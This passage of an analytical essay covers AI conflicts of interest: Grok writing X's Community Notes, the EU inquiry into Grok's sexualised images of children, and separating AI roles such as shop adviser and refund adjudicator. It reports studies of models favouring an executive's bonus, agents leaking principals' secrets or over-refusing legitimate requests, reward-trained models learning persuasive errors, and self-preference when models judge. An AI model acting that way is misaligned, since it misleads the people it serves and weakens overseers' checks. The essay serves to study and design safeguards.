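Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is the user's own tendency to do so. The factor *f*ᵤ represents the user's viewpoint, which the software infers from her past ratings, and *f*ₙ represents how far the note appeals to that viewpoint. The remaining approval goes into *i*ₙ, the note's helpfulness score.

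Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and that *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.4 for all of them. A partisan note has an *f*ₙ of 0.4 and an *i*ₙ of 0.1. The larger group rates it 0.9 on average and the smaller group 0.1, for an overall average of 0.74. A neutral note has an *f*ₙ of zero and an *i*ₙ of 0.3, so both groups rate it 0.7. The partisan note has the higher average rating, but the neutral note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, is three times as high.

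Requiring support from both sides protects against a majority that promotes its own side's claims, but it also keeps many useful notes from appearing. Fortune reported on a study that found over 90 per cent of notes never appear. Some lack enough ratings, and others have support from only one side. A true note on a divisive subject can fail because one group dislikes it.

### When Grok writes and people rate

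In July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build AI note writers, with the slogan "Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025). The first began writing notes that September. By June 2026, the company's own Community Writer, which uses Grok, wrote 52 per cent of the notes X displayed. That figure comes from the team that built Community Writer, but an independent tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, also shows that AI's share of displayed notes peaked at more than half in May.

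The Community Writer considers posts on which users have requested a note, as well as posts where they have asked Grok whether something is true. Questions to the fact-checker therefore affect which posts the note writer considers. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Grok 4.20 and CN Grok then search the web and X, and either draft a note or decline to.

Next, several filters assess the drafts. A customised Grok model predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, another filter compares it with recent failures, and a third compares pictures in the post with screenshots of the sources. In the largest of four groups of posts, Grok drafted notes on about 77,000 posts during four weeks in June. The filters rejected the drafts for all but about 9,000 of these posts before people decided which notes would appear. X eventually displayed notes on 946.

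Human raters then see the remaining notes, labelled as AI-generated. A simpler model saves volunteers' time by using early ratings to withdraw notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer produced 52 per cent of displayed notes while using 22 per cent of all ratings.

In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes. When a contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it and other contributors suggest changes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that at first only contributors with a strong record could start one.

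The number of notes that X displays each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42 per cent had notes only from AI. Another 30 per cent had notes only from people, which suggests that volunteers still find things that AI misses.

Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined seven months of public data and found that X displayed 18 per cent of AI notes and 9 per cent of human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), by Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker, field-tested one AI writer and found that X displayed 13 per cent of the AI writer's notes and 18 per cent of human ones. But raters rejected 1 per cent of the AI writer's notes, compared with 4 per cent of human ones, and the AI writer was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later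 and they received fewer ratings.

All these figures measure what raters accept, not whether the notes are accurate. An earlier study, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came out in 2024, before AI writers existed. Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that a model trained to win high ratings might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. CN Grok and the Grok model that screens its drafts are both trained using data on what people have found helpful. If raters tend to fall for a certain kind of weak evidence, both models could learn to favour it.

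Human raters catch some errors. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they kept an AI-written note that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" from appearing. They are more likely to catch a mistake like that than a false statistic with a plausible source, especially if neither political side has a reason to object to the statistic.

X has also partly separated its own note writer, the Community Writer, from the rest of the company. The writer is open-source, uses the same public interface as outside developers' writers and has to earn its daily quota of notes in the same way. These are sensible protections against self-preferencing. The competition may still be uneven, because X forbids outsiders to use its content to train a foundation or frontier model, while the company has trained a Grok model specially for notes.

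### If AI also did the rating

The system is short of volunteers. More than half of the undecided notes in June had fewer than ten ratings, which is roughly the minimum for display. Grok may be making the shortage worse. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok arrived than they would have if earlier trends had continued. The R Street study found that the number of human notes was fairly stable from September 2025, so any decline may have come earlier.

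X could fill the gap by letting AI rate notes, which it does not do now. Notes would appear sooner, and more of them would get a decision. But the formula gives weight to agreement because the raters are different people with different views, and a thousand copies of Grok would make many of the same mistakes. If X gave half of them a conservative persona and half a liberal one, the two halves would disagree on familiar political questions but might still accept the same invented statistic. The formula would then count a single error as agreement between opponents. Grok might also favour its own notes, as some models favour their own text when used as judges.

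A more careful design would use a model that predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. Li and colleagues propose such a model for training AI writers. If X also used it to decide which notes to display, the writers would be trained to score well on the same model that selects their notes. Nobody would notice when the model's predictions stopped matching people's opinions unless volunteers kept rating at least a sample of notes.

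Li and colleagues suggest giving AI a smaller role at the rating stage. One AI would argue against a note, another would defend it, and a person would decide. This could help volunteers who have no time to check the sources. It would work better if the two models came from different companies.

### The European investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised images of adults and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 such images of children.

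On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also extended a case from December 2023 to cover X's recommender systems, including the switch to a Grok-based ranker, according to PPC Land. Neither step concerns the accuracy of Grok's fact-checks. The Commission had fined X €120 million the previous month, but for breaching transparency rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026).

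The Grok case was still undecided in early December 2026. Part of it may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three published reports lists Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. She wants the Commission to rule that a platform cannot leave out a service it has built into its own.

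That would be a reasonable reading, since users call up Grok and see its answers inside X's conversations. It would bring Grok's fact-checking into X's risk assessments too, but X could still use its own model to check claims about its owner.

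## How far the roles can be separated inside an AI deployment

X could reduce Grok's conflict of interest over posts about Musk by writing a separate prompt for those posts, training another model to check them, renting a model from a different company to do so, or leaving the checking to volunteers. A shop that wants honest advice and fair refund decisions has similar choices. Each option addresses some causes of bias (the operator's incentive, its instructions or the model's dispositions) but not others.

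| Level of separation | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts for one model | Sales instructions in the wrong role | Incentive, dispositions, shared data | Maintaining several prompts | The prompts, and repeated tests |
| Separate instances, memory and data | Sales instructions and commercial data | Incentive, dispositions | Lost context, access controls | Access logs, planted data |
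| Separately trained models | Habits learned in training for another role | Incentive, weaknesses of a shared base model | Training and testing each model | Training targets and records |
| Models from different makers | Most favouritism towards a model's own text or maker | Incentive, mistakes that many models share | A second supplier, wider data sharing | Model names and versions, error tests |
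| A different company | The operator's direct control and much of its incentive | The new company's wish to keep its client, dispositions | Fees and delay | Ownership, contracts, payment terms |
| A person or outside body with the final say | The model's power to decide alone, and the operator's if the body is independent | Deference to the model's draft, human bias | Staff time and delay | Reversal rates, planted errors |

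An operator can combine these levels, and a later level does not include all the earlier ones. For example, an outside refund company might use the same model as the shop, with the same weaknesses.

### Separate prompts and separate data

Changing a model's prompt is easy and can change its advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on a research programme or a marketing campaign. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the forecast was just above this target, and in others it was $30,000 short, a gap the cut would close. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version of the prompt told it to be objective.

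When the forecast fell short, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the budget, compared with 4.3 per cent for models that reported to the auditor. Some caution about a shortfall may be sensible, so the difference of 3.8 percentage points is a better measure of loyalty to the chief executive, but it was only borderline significant. A follow-up with four models gives clearer evidence. All four always reported to the chief executive, but the extra cut was 12.2 percentage points when the bonus was his and 4.2 when it was another executive's.

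A separate prompt with a different reporting line may therefore help a little, but it doesn't make the model ignore what it has read. When the bonus was at risk, 41 per cent of the explanations written for the auditor still mentioned it. Instructing the model that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence the recommendation worked better, reducing the extra cut from 9.7 to 1.9 points. A simpler option for a shop is to keep the margin figures out of the adviser's data.

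Withholding a secret from a model is more reliable than telling the model to keep it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models as agents that represent one person while talking to another. In one example, a woman selling her car for $15,000 tells the agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000, and a buyer presses it for her lowest price. Nine models did fairly well overall, but they still leaked something in 12 per cent of conversations, and in 18 per cent on a set of new cases. Three others were so cautious that they often refused legitimate requests. Neither better instructions nor extra training solved both problems, because reducing leaks tended to increase refusals.

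Training may explain part of this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers typically train a model for one user and one context, so the model doesn't reliably keep different parties' information separate. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a shared agent may see more information than any one of the people it serves. If the agent has no rule for settling their conflicting aims, it may favour whoever writes most assertively.

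Using separate instances for the roles avoids much of this problem. An instance is a running copy of a model, and ordinary software can control which files each copy may open. A copy cannot leak information it never received, but the shop still has to watch for indirect signals. If the sales software sorts the product list by margin before the adviser reads it, the adviser may favour the first few products without seeing the margins.

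The operator also has to control who can change the rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes a design in which language models suggest actions, but conventional software approves them only if they comply with written policies. Another component settles conflicts between suggestions. The models cannot edit the policies, and two people must sign any change. A refund agent built this way could not rewrite its own instructions, though the shop could still adopt an unfair refund policy.

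### Separate training

An adviser that has learned to increase sales may keep doing so after the shop removes the margin data. Training the roles separately lets the operator give each one a suitable target. For example, the operator could reward the adviser when customers are still satisfied three months later, and the refund adjudicator when its decisions match those of independent experts. An outsider would need to see these targets, because a model's answers don't reveal what its developer rewarded.

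Most operators would train two versions of an existing model, which would probably share many weaknesses. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how well 37 models check answers to maths, logic and factual questions. They calculated how much accuracy rises when the system keeps only the answers that the checker accepts. Accuracy rose least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when a related model checked them, and most when the checker came from another model family.

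In an invented example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. A checker closely related to the model accepts 63 of the correct answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, so 72 per cent of the accepted answers are correct. An unrelated checker accepts the same 63 correct answers but only 9 wrong ones, which raises the share to 87.5 per cent. The related checker costs just as much to run but improves on the model's original 70 per cent by only about two percentage points.

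### Whether a second model is an independent check

Buying the second model from another company should help with favouritism, since the new model didn't write the product page and its maker has no stake in the first model. But the two models may still make the same mistakes, so the second opinion may not be fully independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guesses. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so the two best models on the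 market may not be very independent of each other.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A shop's refund model and a second model each get 10 per cent of claims wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 per cent of 10 per cent of claims, which is 1 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ* and each has an error rate of *p*, the formula is:

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

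If the refund model and its checker each get 10 per cent of claims wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 6.4 per cent, of claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the refund model gets 100 wrong. The checker catches 36 of these errors, whereas an independent one would catch 90. The two models agree on 928 claims, and 64 of those shared verdicts are wrong. A shop that sent only the disagreements to a person would miss all 64.

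A correlation of 0.6 is high but realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. The average for all pairs was 0.39, and the correlation was only slightly lower for pairs from different companies than for pairs from the same company.

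Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *φ*, it is:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

For the nine models, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases.

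Adding more models helps very little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models provided only about two effective votes. Replacing one or two strong but similar models with weaker, less similar ones did improve small panels. Finding those replacements required questions with known answers, so a shop would need a set of past claims decided by independent people.

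Both studies rely largely on the same collection of sentence puzzles, and people also disagree about many of them. Refund claims may be clearer. But when Kohli tested the nine models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they again provided about two effective votes, although they were right 93 per cent of the time. Asking the models to reason first made their errors on the sentence puzzles more alike.

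These results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model from another family can be a useful checker. Its usefulness probably depends on the claim. Almost any capable model should detect that the refund model has added up an order incorrectly, but different models may all interpret "up to an hour" the same way when judging whether it is a promise. An operator should measure the correlation on its own claims before it pays for a second model.

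### Outside companies and people with the final say

Using a second model to decide refunds still leaves the shop in charge, because the shop chooses both models, writes the refund policy and keeps the money when a refund is refused. Having an outside company decide weakens the incentive to refuse, but it may create an incentive to favor the shop, because a company that rules against the shop too often could lose its contract.

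US warranty law has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. A manufacturer or seller can write a dispute procedure into its product warranty, but the procedure must comply with the eCFR's *Informal Dispute Settlement Procedures* (1975). The company must commit the money in advance and may not give the procedure's staff conflicting duties. If only one or two people decide a case, they may not be directly involved in making, distributing, selling or servicing any product. The procedure is free for customers and normally takes no more than 40 days. Customers can still go to court, where the decision counts as evidence.

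EU law is stricter about who counts as independent. *Directive 2013/11/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) does not cover a trader's own complaint system. It covers people whom a single trader employs or pays to settle disputes only if the member state allows this and they meet extra conditions. The directive's chapter *Access to and Requirements Applicable to ADR Entities and ADR Procedures* (2013) requires them to have a budget separate from the trader's, serve terms of at least three years, and promise not to work for the trader for three years afterwards.

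The European Union's amending *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires a dispute body that uses automated means in its decisions to tell the parties in advance. Either party can then ask for a review by a person who meets the requirements of expertise, independence and impartiality. The directive also creates an information barrier for cases where the trader alone pays the people who decide. In those cases, the body may see only data that relates strictly to the case and that the trader or customer has specifically provided. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the rules apply 32 months after the directive enters into force, which would be around September 2028.

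A right to human review is useful only if the reviewer does more than approve the model's draft, so the operator should give her enough time and have her read the customer's claim before the draft.

### Registers of conflicts and recusal

Some conflicts of interest arise only in certain cases. A human judge with such a conflict is expected to leave the case to somebody else. European Union rules require a consumer dispute body to replace a person who has a conflict. If it can't, it must propose sending the case to another body where possible. As a last resort, it may let the person continue, but only if it tells both parties about the conflict and neither objects.

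The blogger elmerdata argues in *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?* that a conflicted adjudicator is harder to replace when it is an AI system, because a new instance of the same model may have the same conflict. Relying on the model to announce its own conflicts is also risky, because it may miss them or use recusal to send a case to a more favourable judge. The post recommends the approach of the US National Science Foundation, which defines in advance what counts as a conflict for reviewers, such as a recent joint publication, and checks for conflicts administratively.

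A shop could keep a similar register and have ordinary software check it before assigning a claim. One entry might cover products whose pages the refund model wrote. Claims about them would go to a model from another company, and a person would review any refusal. Another entry might cover disputes over what the shop's adviser told the customer, which would go straight to a person. If a product's manufacturer also owned the model, the register would exclude that model from the case.

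When every available judge has a conflict of interest, American courts apply the rule of necessity, which lets one of them hear the case anyway. A shop can rarely make the same argument, because someone outside it could nearly always decide the claim, though perhaps at a higher cost.

### The vacuum cleaner shop with separate roles

In the original shop, one assistant recommended the cordless cleaner, wrote its product page and ruled on the refund. The shop could instead use three systems and give each only the information it needs.

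| System | What it receives | What it does not receive | Who pays for it and can retrain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Product data, margins, deals with brands | Advice chats, refund files | The sales department |
| Adviser | Product data, prices, complaint rates | Margins, deals with brands, sales targets | Customer service, which has no sales target |
| Refund adjudicator | The claim, the order, the page as the customer saw it, the chat about the purchase, the manufacturer's data sheet | Margins, the customer's total spending, refund targets | A refund office with a fixed annual budget, and changes need a signature from outside sales and finance |

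The dog owner describes her flat, and the adviser compares the cleaners without knowing which earns the shop the most. The recommender that orders the list uses the same data as the adviser. Any paid placements are labelled and appear outside the advice, as in ChatGPT. The shop still chooses what to stock, so its incentive remains. If it stocks only high-margin cleaners, the adviser will honestly recommend the best of a poor selection.

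When the battery lasts only twenty-five minutes, she files a claim. The adjudicator needs the exact words of the chat, because the adviser may have repeated the promise of an hour or made another, and a summary could leave out the sentence that decides the case. But the chat may also include details that count against her, such as a plan to clean her car with the machine. The US warranty rule would require the adjudicator to show both sides any information that contradicts either side's account and let them respond. The shop could do the same by sending her the whole file before deciding.

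The shop should log the version of the product page, the prompts and models in use, the files each system opened, and the reasons for the decision. The US warranty rule requires dispute bodies to keep their records for at least four years and have them audited every year. The shop could do the same. An auditor could also test the barriers. So and Imas suggest changing only whether the model's superior gains from one answer to a task. The auditor would double the recorded margin on one cleaner and check that the adviser's recommendations change no more than they do when the same test is repeated with the margin unchanged.

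The adjudicator may approve refunds on its own, but a person in the refund office reviews every proposed refusal. Suppose it approves 800 of 1,000 claims and proposes to refuse 200. If each review takes 12 minutes and staff cost $30 an hour, the reviews cost $1,200. If a tenth of the proposed refusals are wrong and each cleaner costs $200, 20 customers get back a total of $4,000 because of the reviews. For an $8 brush, the $6 review would cost nearly as much as the refund, so the shop might do better to pay such claims automatically.

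If the person also refuses the refund, the customer can appeal free of charge to an outside body that has its own budget and does not use the shop's model. The shop agrees in advance to follow that body's decisions. The appeal does the most to counter the shop's incentive to refuse, because the earlier decisions all come from the company that would pay the refund.

The main objection to this arrangement is that separation discards useful information. An adviser that receives no information about refund claims will keep recommending a cleaner with a bad battery. The shop can avoid this by giving the adviser totals from the refund office, but not margins or sales targets. The totals should count complaints as well as refunds, or wrongful refusals would distort them. Some useful information will still be lost. A single assistant might remember that a customer has weak wrists and suggest a lighter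 replacement, whereas a separate refund system would have to ask her or get permission to see her earlier chats.

Three systems also cost more to build, test and update than one. A large retailer can afford this, but a shop with four employees doesn't have separate sales and refund departments in the first place. The shop would get more protection for its money by leaving profit margins out of the adviser's data and joining an outside complaints scheme than by training its own models.

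### A duty of loyalty instead

The main alternative is to leave the design to companies and make them legally responsible for disloyal advice. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) want AI shopping agents to have the duties that agency law imposes on people who act for others. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, even if another airline paid the agent's operator a commission.

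Owens and Law compare the present situation to an estate agent representing both the buyer and the seller of a house, which they think no agent can do loyally. Many US states allow it if both clients consent. Erickson also cites a definition of loyalty that forbids self-dealing only when the beneficiary has not consented. If clicking "accept" on a page of terms counted as consent, the duty of loyalty would change very little. Lange's version of the duty is harder to avoid, because it comes from the assistant's design and can bind the company even if the company's contract disclaims it.

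Under Lange's approach, each duty belongs to whoever controls the relevant choice. The model's maker would be responsible if it trained the model to favour its own products, and the shop would be responsible for how it monitors and revises its assistant. They would share the duty for decisions they made together. This approach has an advantage over separation inside the shop because it also covers the maker's decisions during training. Lange leaves open who would owe the duty when people run a freely available model on their own computers.

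Loyalty is hard to enforce, though. The dog owner is unlikely to suspect that anything was wrong with the advice she got, and if she does, a court may struggle to establish what a loyal adviser would have recommended. Owens and Law expect companies to object that their models are too complex to guarantee loyalty, and reply that this would be a reason not to deploy them at all. That is a fair standard for an agent that manages someone's savings, but it is too strict for one that compares vacuum cleaners, since no shop can guarantee that every human employee gives loyal advice either.

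Lange's strict view of conflicts makes enforcement easier because it treats the conflict itself as the breach. The customer could rely on a log showing that the adviser received the margins, or on a training target that rewarded sales, without having to prove that another cleaner was better. Companies would then have a legal reason to separate the roles and document the separation, so the two approaches work better together.

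A company's managers already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a promise to put users first could conflict with those duties whenever honest advice reduced profit. Lange notes that Lina Khan and David Pozen disputed an earlier proposal to treat digital services as fiduciaries. Erickson answers the more general worry about feasibility by pointing to law firms and medical practices, which operate under such duties. But doctors and lawyers also need licences, which they can lose, and AI companies have no equivalent.

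A loyal adviser could also become overbearing. Erickson considers a user who asks for help choosing a vape. An assistant that considered only her health might refuse. Erickson would prefer it to warn her and still give the information, but admits that the boundary depends on how severe and likely the harm is. A rule that keeps profit margins out of the adviser's data avoids this question, because nobody has to decide what is good for the customer.

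US regulators are not about to impose such a duty on AI in general. Even for investment software, the SEC would have to start again with a new proposal. Courts could still recognise a duty for particular assistants under a test like Lange's.

A duty of loyalty to the customer would also be wrong for the refund adjudicator. It would give the adjudicator a reason to approve false claims at the expense of the shop or, on Amazon, an outside seller.
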